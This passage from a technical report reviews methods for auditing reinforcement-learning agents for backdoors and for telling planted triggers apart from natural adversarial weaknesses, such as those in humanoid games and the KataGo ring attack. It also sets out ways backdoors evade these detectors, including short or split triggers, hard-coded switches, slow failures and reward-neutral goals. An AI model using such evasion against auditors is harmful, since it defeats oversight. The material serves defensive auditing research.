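Both searches reward an opponent for making the suspect agent lose, whatever causes the loss. But an agent that nobody tampered with can also collapse when its opponent behaves in a certain way. Guo and colleagues call such an accidental weakness a natural Trojan. An auditor who mistakes this weakness for a backdoor may accuse an honest supplier.

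### Agents that collapse without a backdoor

An adversarial policy is an opponent that beats an agent by exploiting a weakness nobody planted. Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies against agents that Bansal and colleagues had released. Those agents had practised against older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. Each adversary trained with PPO for 20 million steps against one frozen agent and received a reward only at the end of a game.

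In the game You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal one. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical value. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary, but a normal blocker's win rate against it rose to 78%. The runner had been falling because it saw the adversary's posture, much as a backdoored agent fails when it sees its trigger.

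In Sumo, a humanoid loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One agent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle this adversary. Against two other agents, adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won. The three agents differed only in the random seed used in training, so accidental weaknesses can vary a lot between otherwise similar agents.

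Odd behaviour alone was usually not enough to win. Opponents that moved at random or went limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, but 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. The Sumo figure is weak evidence, because a limp humanoid probably falls and loses before it tests the other player. In You Shall Not Pass, a fallen blocker stays in the game, so the runner could evidently cope with most postures of a fallen blocker, and it took training to find one that it could not cope with.

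Adversaries also did much worse in Sumo with ants than with humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the adversary can manipulate only 15 numbers through an ant's joint positions, compared with 24 through a humanoid's. A pseudo-trigger found on a humanoid may therefore be more likely to be an ordinary weakness than one found on an ant.

In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) strengthened the attack by adding a term to PPO's objective that rewards the adversary for changing the victim's actions. A second network imitates the victim so the attacker can predict its next action. An explanation technique then estimates how much the victim attends to the adversary at each step, and the new term gets more weight when attention is high. The adversary's average win rate rose from 50% to 60% in the MuJoCo games and from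 90% to 100% in a simulated Pong. In MuJoCo, the adversary reached a 50% win rate after 11 million iterations instead of 20 million.

This attack needs the victim's observations and actions but not its parameters, which is roughly the access an auditor has. Better search methods will therefore probably find more accidental weaknesses as well as more backdoors.

### The same problem in superhuman Go programs

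The simulated humanoids are clumsy, and stronger agents might not have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go-playing program. KataGo combines a neural network with tree search, and it plays better when it examines more positions before each move.

Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early and repeated the attack. The second adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured it, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. Amateur players can beat this second adversary, but it won more than 97%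 of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

The ring weakness looks much like a backdoor, since KataGo plays superbly until a particular pattern appears and then makes a losing blunder. But the same attack also worked on other Go programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which suggests the cause is in how such programs learn.

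The weakness has also been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new adversaries against each.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made ring positions, December 2023 version | KataGo gives away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| The same, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
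| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring with many stones open to capture | 81% | 512 |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | A ring with small groups inside it | 78% | 65,536 |

Examining more positions helps only partly. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by the institute FAR.AI, reports that another ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when that version examined 4,096 positions per move, and 27% when it examined 65,536. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer wrote that the attacks in the last two rows of the table still exploit the ring weakness.

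Players still report beating Go programs this way. The Go champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can beat the best programs by "playing dumb" with messy moves, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). A livestream remark is weaker evidence than the 2024 tests.

### How the two training objectives differ

Let $r_t$ be the reward of the agent under attack. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an adversarial policy maximises

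$$-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t .$$

PolicyCleanse's probing policy maximises the same sum as an adversarial policy, cut off at the end of the performing phase, plus the final reward. Only that reward distinguishes the two. To earn it, the probing policy must cause a failure that continues for 50 steps after it stops acting, and against a humanoid it has only 10 steps to do so. An opponent that wins by constant pressure should therefore not earn the final reward.

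An opponent that wins through its posture might still pass, because its body remains in view after it stops moving. If Gleave and colleagues' blocker went limp after 10 steps, it might end up in a position that still made the runner fall. Their limp opponents almost never won, which suggests that most resting positions are harmless, but those opponents had not first moved into a chosen pose. To test this directly, one could let known adversarial policies act for 10 steps, then make them passive and count how often the victim still fails. None of these papers reports that test. It would take little compute, since Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary in about eight hours on four processor cores.

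Plan2Cleanse's score is also a truncated version of the adversarial objective, but it has no final reward and no passive phase. Its replay test shows that a failure is repeatable, but an ordinary weakness can be repeatable too.

### The defenders' evidence

Guo and colleagues respond to the natural Trojan objection by pointing out that their search found no pseudo-triggers on benign agents, and that most of the sequences it found on backdoored agents were close to the real triggers and far from normal play. They report no further experiment on the question.

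The clean result on benign agents is encouraging, because Gleave and colleagues showed that similar agents have exploitable weaknesses. The short performing phase and the passive opponent may well have filtered these out, but the search may also have been too short to find them. The published algorithm plays one 60-step episode per iteration for humanoids, so 2,500 iterations would be 150,000 steps, less than 1% of the 20 million that Gleave and colleagues used. The running time of more than six hours suggests that the real number was higher, but the paper gives no total. The benign and backdoored agents also had different architectures, which further weakens the result.

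Guo and colleagues compared the sequences their search found with the real triggers using t-SNE, which plots complicated data as points on a flat map, generally placing similar items close together. The sequences were clearly separate from normal actions in all four games, and for humanoids they lay close to the real trigger. In Run to Goal with ants, the real trigger lay on the boundary between normal actions and the sequences found, so the search had caused the failure without finding anything that closely resembled the trigger.

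In each environment, Chen and colleagues measured the distance from one real trigger to 100 sequences found by Plan2Cleanse and to 100 from benign play. The table gives the average straight-line (L2) distances.

| Distance between | Ants | Humanoids | Wireless network, responsive backdoor | Wireless network, unresponsive backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trigger and found sequences | 1.884 | 2.512 | 0.768 | 0.775 |
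| Real trigger and benign play | 2.384 | 3.703 | 1.144 | 1.114 |
| Found sequences and benign play | 2.537 | 4.367 | 1.013 | 1.009 |

For humanoids, the sequences the method found were 32% closer to the real trigger than benign play was, and for ants they were 21% closer. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method recovers the real backdoor pattern and that its sequences are distinct from "benign or adversarial trajectories". But they give no distances for adversarial trajectories, which harm the agent without using the backdoor.

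The resemblance could also arise simply because some of the planted triggers were random action sequences and the search draws many of its actions at random. Two random sequences could resemble each other more than either resembles skilled play, even if the search had learned nothing about the backdoor. A fairer comparison would include sequences that the search tried and rejected. If the successful sequences were clearly closer to the real trigger than the rejected ones, chance could not explain the resemblance. Both this explanation and the proposed comparison are inferred from the experiment's design.

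An auditor does not have the real trigger, so they can only measure the last row of the table, the distance from benign play. That distance would also be large for an adversarial policy, such as a blocker that never stands up. Gleave and colleagues found a similar result inside the victim's network. They modelled its activity during normal games, and the adversary produced the least typical activity of any opponent they tried, slightly less typical than a random one. Unfamiliar behaviour is therefore no evidence that someone planted the failure.

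### Sumo, where almost any movement works

Guo and colleagues' backdoored Sumo humanoids are the hardest case because even an untrained probing policy can make them fail. PolicyCleanse flags these agents, which counts as a correct detection because they do contain backdoors. But they might have failed the same test without a backdoor if learning from recordings had left them unable to handle unfamiliar opponents.

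An auditor can measure how selective the failure is by playing the suspect agent against many untrained probing policies, each with different random parameters. Suppose the agent falls in 90 of 100 replays of a pseudo-trigger. If it also falls in 85 of 100 games against untrained policies, the search has found little beyond general fragility. The agent is then unfit for use, but the cause is still unknown. If it falls in only 2 of the 100 games, it is responding to something specific. That still does not prove a backdoor, since KataGo's ring weakness is specific too. This check is an inference from the Sumo result, and Guo and colleagues do not report how often untrained policies succeeded.

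### Checks an auditor can run

Guo and colleagues tested PolicyCleanse's passive phase on benign agents, but not on known adversarial policies. The auditor can learn more by changing one thing at the moment the opponent stops, since the effect of each change should depend on why the agent is failing. A BackdooRL agent keeps failing because its LSTM retains the trigger, whereas the runner in You Shall Not Pass failed because of what it was observing. An agent can also fail because the opponent's body is in its way.

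| Change when the opponent stops | Backdoor held in memory | Misleading posture | Opponent in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the opponent from the agent's observations | Failure continues | Agent recovers | Failure continues |
| Clear the agent's memory | Agent recovers | Failure continues | Failure continues |
| Move the opponent's body far away | Failure continues | Agent probably recovers | Agent recovers |

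These predictions are inferred from how each failure works. The closest published test is Gleave and colleagues' masking experiment, which hid the opponent for the whole game. The auditor has to act before the agent starts to topple, because a humanoid that is already falling will probably hit the ground whatever the cause. The auditor should try each change in ordinary games too, since the change itself may do harm. For example, hiding a normal blocker raised the runner's losses from 47% to 78%.

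If clearing the agent's memory restores its performance, the failure depends on something stored there. A BackdooRL backdoor would behave this way, but a strange movement might also disrupt a benign LSTM for a while. The result therefore narrows down the mechanism but doesn't show that anyone planted it.

A second check is to replay the pseudo-trigger from other environment seeds, though Chen and colleagues do not report using their replays to separate backdoors from weaknesses. A sequence that works from only one starting position may depend on an unlucky stance or a collision. Success from many positions does not establish a backdoor, because Gleave and colleagues' adversary won 86% of games across varied starts against an agent that had none. Failure from other positions does not rule one out either, since the starting position can also affect whether a real trigger works.

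The most informative check is probably to compare the suspect with independently trained agents of the same architecture. If they collapse in the same way, the game or the training method is a more likely cause than a backdoor. Guo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both searched benign agents, but only to estimate false alarms in general. Using the comparison to explain a particular suspect's failure is an inference, supported by how widespread the ring weakness was among Go programs.

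The auditor should run a new search for a similar failure on each comparison agent, because replaying the same moves can miss one. The original KataGo adversary won only 2.5% of games against Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer when the transformer examined 512 positions per move. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78%, even with the transformer examining 65,536 positions per move.

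The three Sumo agents differ enough to show that one comparison agent is too few. Training a new agent takes at least 680 million steps, at least 34 times as many as training one of Gleave and colleagues' adversaries, so using published agents, where they exist, requires less computation. The comparison agents must also have independent training data, because agents that learned from the same poisoned recordings or practice opponent could share a backdoor.

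### Whether the distinction matters for repair

If the auditor plans to repair the agent anyway, the cause of a failure matters less than the failure itself, because an opponent can exploit a planted backdoor or an ordinary weakness. An ordinary weakness may even be more dangerous, because anyone with a copy of the agent can search for it, while a backdoor's trigger starts out as the attacker's secret. Human experts have learned to carry out the ring attack, which exploits an ordinary weakness in Go programs, without a computer's help.

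The cause affects what else the auditor should investigate. A backdoor is a reason to check the supplier's other agents and the training data, while an ordinary weakness is a reason to check every agent trained the same way, whoever supplied it.

Whether a weakness was planted may also affect how long a repair lasts. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against its adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary then beat the repaired runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original, by lying on the ground and tripping it. Training KataGo on ring positions stopped the original attack completely, but Tseng and colleagues report that training that adversary further raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. A planted backdoor might be easier to remove for good, since the attacker taught the agent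 one particular response, but none of these papers compares repairs of planted and ordinary weaknesses. An auditor who cannot tell whether a weakness was planted should train a new opponent against the repaired agent, because replaying the old pseudo-trigger would miss a new variant.

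## Triggers and backdoors that the search can miss

When a search finds nothing, the agent may be clean, or its backdoor may break one of the assumptions behind the search. There are six of them:

- The trigger fits within the $N$ steps in which the opponent acts.
- The trigger works from the starting states that the auditor tests.
- The auditor's opponent can physically perform it.
- Movements close to the trigger also work.
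- The failure outlasts the trigger.
- The failure is large and lowers the reward that the auditor measures.

BackdooRL agents satisfy all six reasonably well, and most published detection rates for competitive games come from tests on them. Those rates may not carry over to backdoors built in other ways.

### Triggers that don't fit into the performing phase

PolicyCleanse lets its opponent act for 40 steps against ants and 10 against humanoids, so an attacker's trigger can easily be longer than the opponent's entire sequence of actions. This hardly matters for BackdooRL agents, since Guo and colleagues detected longer triggers more often than short ones. The network probably reacts to parts of the trigger, and a longer trigger has more parts for the search to find. Long triggers also do more damage, which makes the failure easier to see.

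Short triggers are therefore harder for the search to find, and an attacker loses little by using one on humanoids. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, five idle steps were enough to cut the humanoid's win rate in Run to Goal to 11.2%. The shortest trigger in the PolicyCleanse test lasted 10 steps, so the test doesn't show how well the search finds shorter ones.

A trigger that works only when performed in full would violate the assumption. Suppose an agent fails only if its opponent raises its left arm, plays normally for 30 steps and then raises the arm again. No 10-step performance can contain both gestures, however well the probing policy learns. An LSTM can remember the first gesture for that long. None of the experiments above included a trigger of this kind. An auditor concerned about such triggers can run some of the searches with a much larger $N$, though this makes training harder.

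### Starting states that the auditor never tries

The first version of the PolicyCleanse paper reports that a BackdooRL backdoor responds from about 70% of starting states. If an auditor picks three starting states at random, the backdoor will fail to respond from all three only 2.7% of the time, so a few seeds are enough for these agents.

A seed changes only how a match begins, so more seeds wouldn't help find a backdoor that responds only near the finish line or at the edge of the Sumo ring. A 10-step performance at the start of the match would never get there. Chen and colleagues point out that a tree search can start from any intermediate state, and they recommend a larger search budget for audits before deployment so that the search can cover different regions of the state space. An auditor could save states from the middle of ordinary matches, including the agent's memory, and search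 from those as well.

Even from a suitable state, the backdoor may respond only occasionally. PolicyCleanse did much worse than Plan2Cleanse on rarely responding backdoors in the wireless network (0.121 against 0.735). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no tree search can try everything and that their method may also miss rare triggers. They suggest repeating the search with other random seeds.

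### Movements that the opponent can't perform

The auditor's opponent has the same body as the attacker's and obeys the same physics, so in principle it can make any movement that the attacker's can, but it may not learn to. If the trigger is a small gesture in the middle of a competent run, a probing policy that starts from scratch would first have to learn to run, and PolicyCleanse gives it no reward for that.

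An auditor could instead start from a trained opponent, such as those Bansal and colleagues released for these games, and use PPO to modify its movements. The search would cover gestures made during good play but might miss the odd flailing that an untrained network easily produces, so it makes sense to try both starting points. No paper discussed here compares them.

In Atari games, the usual trigger is a small patch of pixels, which no player can create by moving. Chen and colleagues handle these triggers separately. They divide the picture into 49 cells, paint over one cell at a time and check whether the agent changes its action. The cell containing the trigger received 60 of 64 votes with one type of patch and 35 of 50 with another. However, a tenth of the pictures in this test already contained the trigger, so the method located it during an attack, which is easier than discovering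 it in a clean game.

### Why near misses make the search possible

The search doesn't need to find the attacker's exact trigger because similar movements can also make the agent fail. Guo and colleagues called this smooth degradation in the first version of their paper, when their method was still named TrojanSeeker. They took real triggers, added increasingly large random changes to the opponent's actions, and ran each game 1,000 times. The agents failed most often after the exact trigger, and the failure rate declined gradually as the changes grew.

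This makes the target much larger, since many sequences close to the trigger cause a failure too. It also guides the search, because a sequence that causes a collapse one time in ten will occasionally earn the probing policy its bonus, and PPO can reinforce that behavior until the collapse becomes frequent.

The chance that random search finds a trigger depends heavily on how precise the opponent's actions must be. Suppose that each number in those actions must fall within a share $f$ of its range, and that the search draws every number independently. A sequence of $n$ numbers then triggers the backdoor with probability $f^n$.

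| Share of each range that works | One ant action (8 numbers) | One humanoid action (17 numbers) | Ten humanoid actions (170 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in $10^{17}$ | 1 in $10^{170}$ |
| 50% | 1 in 256 | 1 in 131,072 | about 1 in $10^{51}$ |
| 90% | 1 in 2.3 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 60 million |

Real BackdooRL agents are far easier to trigger than you would expect from most of this table. If every episode of random search in Chen and colleagues' experiments had the same chance of triggering the backdoor, that chance would be about 1 in 33,000 for humanoids and 1 in 1,100 for ants. These are about the odds of correctly guessing 15 coin flips in a row for the humanoid and 10 for the ant. A ten-step humanoid sequence contains 170 numbers, but random search succeeds about as often as it would if only 15 yes-or-no features of the sequence had to be right.

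Smooth degradation is a finding about networks that learned their trigger from examples. An attacker who doesn't rely on learning can avoid it.

### Hard-coded backdoors

Guo and Huang tested the search on backdoors of this kind, which they call hard-coded. The attacker supplies a clean policy, a separate failing policy and a line of code that switches to the failing one if the trigger appears. A customer who can't read the agent's program won't notice the switch. Guo is also the first author of PolicyCleanse, so he was testing his own earlier method.

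They scored each method by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. If three backdoored cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two benign cases score 0.5 and 0.2, the backdoored case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

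| Game | PolicyCleanse, learned backdoor | PolicyCleanse, hard-coded | PolicyGuard, learned backdoor | PolicyGuard, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 0.617 | 0.502 | 0.766 | 0.827 |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 0.759 | 0.502 | 0.895 | 0.904 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.786 | 0.506 | 0.896 | 0.901 |
| Sumo | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Average | 0.718 | 0.503 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

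PolicyCleanse did no better than guessing on hard-coded backdoors. Guo and Huang attribute this to the backdoors bypassing the agent's learned parameters, which they say defeats any method based on gradients or optimisation. That explanation suits methods that calculate gradients through the suspect network, but PolicyCleanse only plays against the agent and records the reward. The agent loses just as much reward when a program activates the failing policy as when a network does.

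The lack of near misses is a more convincing reason. If the program requires an exact match, every other sequence has no effect, so nothing guides the search toward the trigger and it has almost no chance of finding it by accident. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't specify how closely the opponent's actions have to match. A program that accepted rough matches might be as easy to set off as a trained network.

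The AUROC figures don't show how many agents the search would miss. Guo and Huang scored individual steps of play, using 10,000 state-action pairs, and kept only the first four steps after the trigger for the backdoored play. PolicyCleanse classifies whole agents, and their paper doesn't explain how they converted its output into a score for each step. Its AUROC averages only 0.718 even on learned backdoors, although it classified every such agent correctly in its original test. A method that found no pseudo-trigger and gave every step the same score would get exactly 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.5 is consistent with a complete failure of the search. The share of seeds for which the search found a pseudo-trigger would be more direct evidence.

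### Failures that end with the trigger

PolicyCleanse pays its bonus only if the agent keeps failing after the opponent has gone passive, as BackdooRL agents do.

The supply-chain backdoors of Liu and colleagues don't last that long, because they cause four bad steps by default. If a humanoid with such a backdoor crouched for four steps and then stood up again, it would lose 40 points of height reward, compared with 500 for lying on the ground throughout the observing phase. It would also never fall, so the rule for humanoids would miss it however many times the auditor ran the search. An agent that fails only while its opponent holds a certain posture would also escape detection, because it would recover as soon as the opponent changed posture.

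Plan2Cleanse should do somewhat better here because it has no passive phase. Its rule for ants adds up the reward over the whole replayed sequence, including any failure during the trigger. Four bad steps out of 60 may still be too few to cross the threshold, unless the search learns to repeat the trigger.

### An attacker who knows the test

The search can also miss a failure that lasts long enough but is too mild. In the first version of PolicyCleanse, the threshold for ants was 70 points over the 50 observing steps, so an ant had to lose an average of 1.4 points per step to count as triggered. An ant that lost 1 point per step would not be flagged. If the trigger is standing still, the reference games can raise the threshold even further.

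Guo and colleagues also tested what an attacker who knew their method could do. They trained one backdoored agent for each of the four games to fail more gradually, and the search missed all four. But the attack was also weaker. Across 500 matches, it was at least 19.6% less effective than ordinary BackdooRL in every game, and the agents took 14% to 59% longer to fail. In You Shall Not Pass, Sumo and Run to Goal with ants, the agents did only slightly worse with the trigger than without it.

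Guo and colleagues conclude from this that attackers would have little reason to use BackdooRL or this variant against an auditor who runs PolicyCleanse. They attribute the loss of effectiveness to a weaker failing policy and to the LSTM's limited memory, which is a bigger problem when the failure is slow. They add that a slow failure gives people more time to notice it and take control.

The argument is strongest for the three games in which the backdoor almost stopped working, because an attacker who can pass the test only with a harmless backdoor gains nothing. The paper doesn't make the same claim for Run to Goal with humanoids, so a useful backdoor may have survived there.

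A trigger with a small effect can also be useful to an attacker. Wang and colleagues mention automated trading as one use of competitive agents. If a trigger raises an agent's loss rate from 50% to 55%, the agent loses 50 more rounds in every 1,000. An attacker might prefer that to a collapse that gets the agent withdrawn after the first day.

Failing more slowly could even help the attacker by looking less suspicious to human observers. An ordinary fast-failing humanoid loses Run to Goal in about 54 steps. Slowing it by 14% to 59% would make this 61 to 85 steps. Most of the matches that Wang and colleagues sampled lasted 60 to 70 steps, so a defeat after 65 would look more normal than one after 54. Many automated systems also have nobody watching each decision.

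Four agents are enough to show that evasion is possible, but not to establish the least an attacker would have to give up to achieve it. Part of that loss comes from the LSTM's limited memory, and a network that remembered the trigger for longer might reduce it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks might pass the test and remain effective.

The researchers designed these agents to pass PolicyCleanse at its default settings, but the auditor can change those settings. A longer observing phase would give a slow failure more time to appear, and a lower threshold would catch a milder one, though the auditor would have to test benign agents to see how many false alarms this causes. The paper doesn't report trying either change against the slow-failing agents.

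### Backdoors that leave the reward alone

Yu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the reward can look normal while a backdoor is active. In the games described so far, it can't stay normal if the attacker wants the agent to lose, because a defeat carries a 1,000-point penalty. But an attacker may have a different goal, such as making a network controller respond to a secret signal by giving one phone priority over the others while keeping the total data rate the same. If the controller's reward depends only on the total, no search based on reward will find the backdoor.

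The auditor could replace the reward with a rule that detects the unwanted event, as Chen and colleagues do for falls and lost connections, but would have to know which event to look for. In the example, a rule about unequal treatment would detect the favoured phone, but one about lost connections would not.

To support their objection, Yu and colleagues cite an attack in which the attacker can alter the training rewards only within a limit. They compared three defences against it by how much of the agent's lost performance each one restored, with a score of 1 meaning full recovery. The defences were their own method, BehaviorGuard; SHINE, which reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the agent; and *BIRD*, by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind Plan2Cleanse. BIRD reconstructs the trigger by solving an optimisation problem and then fine-tunes the agent.

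Against ordinary attacks, SHINE scored 1.074, BehaviorGuard 1.054 and BIRD 0.883. Against the attack with limited rewards, SHINE fell to 0.722 and BIRD to 0.641, while BehaviorGuard scored 1.090. The result supports the claim that such attacks weaken defences that look for unusual rewards. It is weaker evidence about PolicyCleanse, which wasn't in the comparison. PolicyCleanse measures the agent's reward during a match, and an attacker who limits the rewards changed in training doesn't necessarily keep that reward normal.

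### Watching for drift in the agent's choices

BehaviorGuard ignores the reward and measures how far the agent's choices have drifted from normal. At each step, the policy gives every possible action $k$ a probability $p_k$. From recordings of clean play, the defender calculates the average $\mu_k$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of that probability. The drift score for the step is

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_k \left( \frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} \right)^2 .$$

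In an invented game with two actions, the agent normally chooses left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities shift to 0.65 and 0.35, the score is 0.25. If they shift to 0.9 and 0.1, each is three standard deviations from its average and the score is 9.

The method combines the average drift over a match with the share of steps with unusual drift scores. These two measures aren't enough in competitive games, because an agent's choices also vary with its opponent's. In Sumo, the backdoored agent's scores clustered more tightly than a clean agent's, the opposite of the Atari result. Yu and colleagues therefore added a measure of how abruptly the pattern of drift changes from one step to the next.

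In tests with BackdooRL agents on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered matches per game, the full method had an AUROC of 0.98 in You Shall Not Pass, 0.97 in Run to Goal with ants and 0.96 in Sumo. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 92%, 90% and 88% of the triggered matches, respectively. Without the added measure, it detected only about half.

If the drift stays high for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard also replaces the agent's action half of the time with a typical action from the same point in clean play. The table shows how often the agent won when the opponent used the trigger.

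| Game | No defence | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 18.3% | 43.6% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 15.9% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal, ants | 18.8% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% |

BehaviorGuard's lead over SHINE is clear only in the game with ants. In the other two games, the gap is smaller than the reported standard deviations. Without a trigger, the protected agents won about as often as unprotected ones, so the interventions did not visibly harm normal play.

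The method's success on these robots is harder to explain. The formula needs a finite list of actions, but the joints of an ant or a humanoid take continuous values. Yu and colleagues list continuous actions as future work for the part that corrects the agent. The replacement action also depends on the time step, not the robot's posture, so a humanoid leaning left at step 30 may get an action recorded when it was leaning right. Someone would need to repeat the experiment on the robots before an auditor relied on it.

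### Watching for unfamiliar behaviour

PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang's method, uses a Gaussian process to estimate how unfamiliar each step looks. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, which is low near training examples and rises with distance from them.

The defender first records 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each in an environment without triggers. A recurrent network converts each state and action into a point, taking the earlier steps into account, and the Gaussian process learns to predict the final reward from these points. During a match, the defender ignores the prediction and looks only at its variance. In a simplified case with one stored example, no noise and a point at distance $d$ from it, the variance is

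$$1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2},$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly familiarity fades. At the stored example the variance is 0. At a distance of $\ell$ it is 0.63, and at $2\ell$ it is 0.98.

The model was built for complete episodes, but a defender in the middle of a match has only the steps so far. PolicyGuard therefore completes the current match with the endings of recorded episodes. It calculates the variance for each combination and averages the middle half of the results. About 64 recorded endings are enough for the best performance.

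This approach can catch a hard-coded backdoor because it doesn't have to find the trigger. The attacker supplies the trigger during the match, and the defender only has to notice that the agent has started behaving strangely. Guo and Huang report that a backdoored robot needs at least 10 bad steps in a row to lose, so an alarm within the first four would leave time to intervene. PolicyGuard only raises the alarm, and another system has to decide what the agent does next.

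Guo and Huang also varied the trigger's length from 5 to 20 steps and report an AUROC above 0.85 at every length for both You Shall Not Pass and Run to Goal with ants. The ant figures don't match their main results, where the AUROC for ants is 0.766 for learned backdoors and 0.827 for hard-coded ones.

PolicyGuard might well also flag an ordinary weakness, such as the one that Gleave and colleagues' adversarial blocker exploited. This helps a defender who wants to prevent a defeat, but an auditor still has to find the cause.

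False alarms could also be a problem. Guo and Huang report a false-alarm rate for only two Atari games, where PolicyGuard wrongly flagged about 10% of benign steps while catching 75% to 80% of the backdoored ones. At that rate, a clean match of 200 steps would set off about 20 alarms. A practical system would have to wait for several alarms close together, as BehaviorGuard does, and would lose some of the time it had gained.

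### What these detectors can tell an auditor

In the competitive-game tests, PolicyGuard and BehaviorGuard both had to detect a trigger that was already active. They are therefore useful for monitoring a deployed agent, but they can't rule out a backdoor before deployment if nobody knows how to trigger it.

Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoored policy drifts slightly even without its trigger, because its probabilities have to stay ready to switch when the trigger appears. If so, an auditor could detect a backdoor without finding a trigger. Their detection figures for competitive games compare triggered matches with clean ones, so they don't test this. A hard-coded backdoor should not cause this drift, because the agent runs the unmodified clean policy until the trigger appears.

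Both methods also need recordings of normal play without the trigger. Yu and colleagues say BehaviorGuard may need new recordings whenever the agent meets new opponents or its policy changes.

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to make the agent's failure look like normal play. In Run to Goal with humanoids and You Shall Not Pass, the agent didn't learn the backdoor until more than 40% of the training games contained the trigger, twice the usual share. Above that level, the agent played much worse in normal matches and its uncertainty rose well above that of benign play. This makes sense for a backdoor that a network has to learn, since actions that closely resemble good play rarely lose a match. The test didn't include hard-coded backdoors, which need no training games. Yu and colleagues haven't yet tested BehaviorGuard against attackers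 who try to keep the drift low.

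## Games with teams and more than two agents

In a two-player test, the probing policy controls the suspect agent's only opponent, the suspect can usually see that opponent, and the auditor can tell from the suspect's reward whether it is failing. In a team game, the auditor has to choose which agent the probing policy controls and whose reward to watch, and the suspect may not see what the probing policy does.

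The main experiments on teams use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft. Each unit on one side has its own trained policy, and a built-in program controls the enemy. A unit observes only what is within its sight range. The team shares one reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning.

### What survives when every other agent is frozen

The reduction to a one-player problem also works with $n$ agents if the auditor freezes all of them except the probing policy. Let the probing policy be agent 1, and let $o_j$ be what agent $j$ observes in state $s$. The probing policy then faces

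$$T_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2, \dots, a_n} \Big( \prod_{j=2}^{n} \pi_j(a_j \mid o_j) \Big)\, T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n).$$

PPO and tree search can therefore still look for harmful moves, and the auditor can still replay each candidate. But every frozen agent with a recurrent network has its own memory, and tree search has to restore all of these memories along with the game. In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) also had to rewind the agents' memories whenever they rewound the simulator while training a backdoored agent.

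The passive phase of PolicyCleanse is harder to use in games with teams or more than two agents. If the probing policy controls a teammate, stopping it leaves the team one fighter short, and the reward falls whether or not anyone has a backdoor. If it controls one of several opponents, the others keep attacking after it stops. Stopping all the opponents could hide a backdoor that needs an active enemy to cause damage, as BLAST does.

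The auditor could instead return the seat to its usual controller after the performing phase. The reference games would start from the same states, but the usual controller would play throughout, so the two sets of games would differ only in the performing phase. Fang and colleagues activate their backdoor in a similar way, by taking over an enemy unit for a few steps and then handing it back to the built-in program. Using the handover as a test is this report's inference from their set-up.

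### Choosing a seat

In a hypothetical battle of eight against eight, one unit is the suspect, and the probing policy could control any of the other 15. Each unit chooses among 10 actions per step, and the performing phase lasts 5 steps. If the probing policy controls $k$ units, there are $10^{5k}$ joint action sequences for each choice of units.

| Units controlled | Ways to choose them | Sequences per choice | Total |
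|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | $10^5$ | 1.5 million |
| 2 | 105 | $10^{10}$ | about $10^{12}$ |
| 3 | 455 | $10^{15}$ | about $5 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 8 | 6,435 | $10^{40}$ | about $6 \times 10^{43}$ |

Trying every seat separately multiplies the work by 15, whereas adding a second unit to the probing policy multiplies the number of sequences by 100,000 for each choice of units. Trying single units first therefore makes sense, although it would miss a trigger that two units must perform together.

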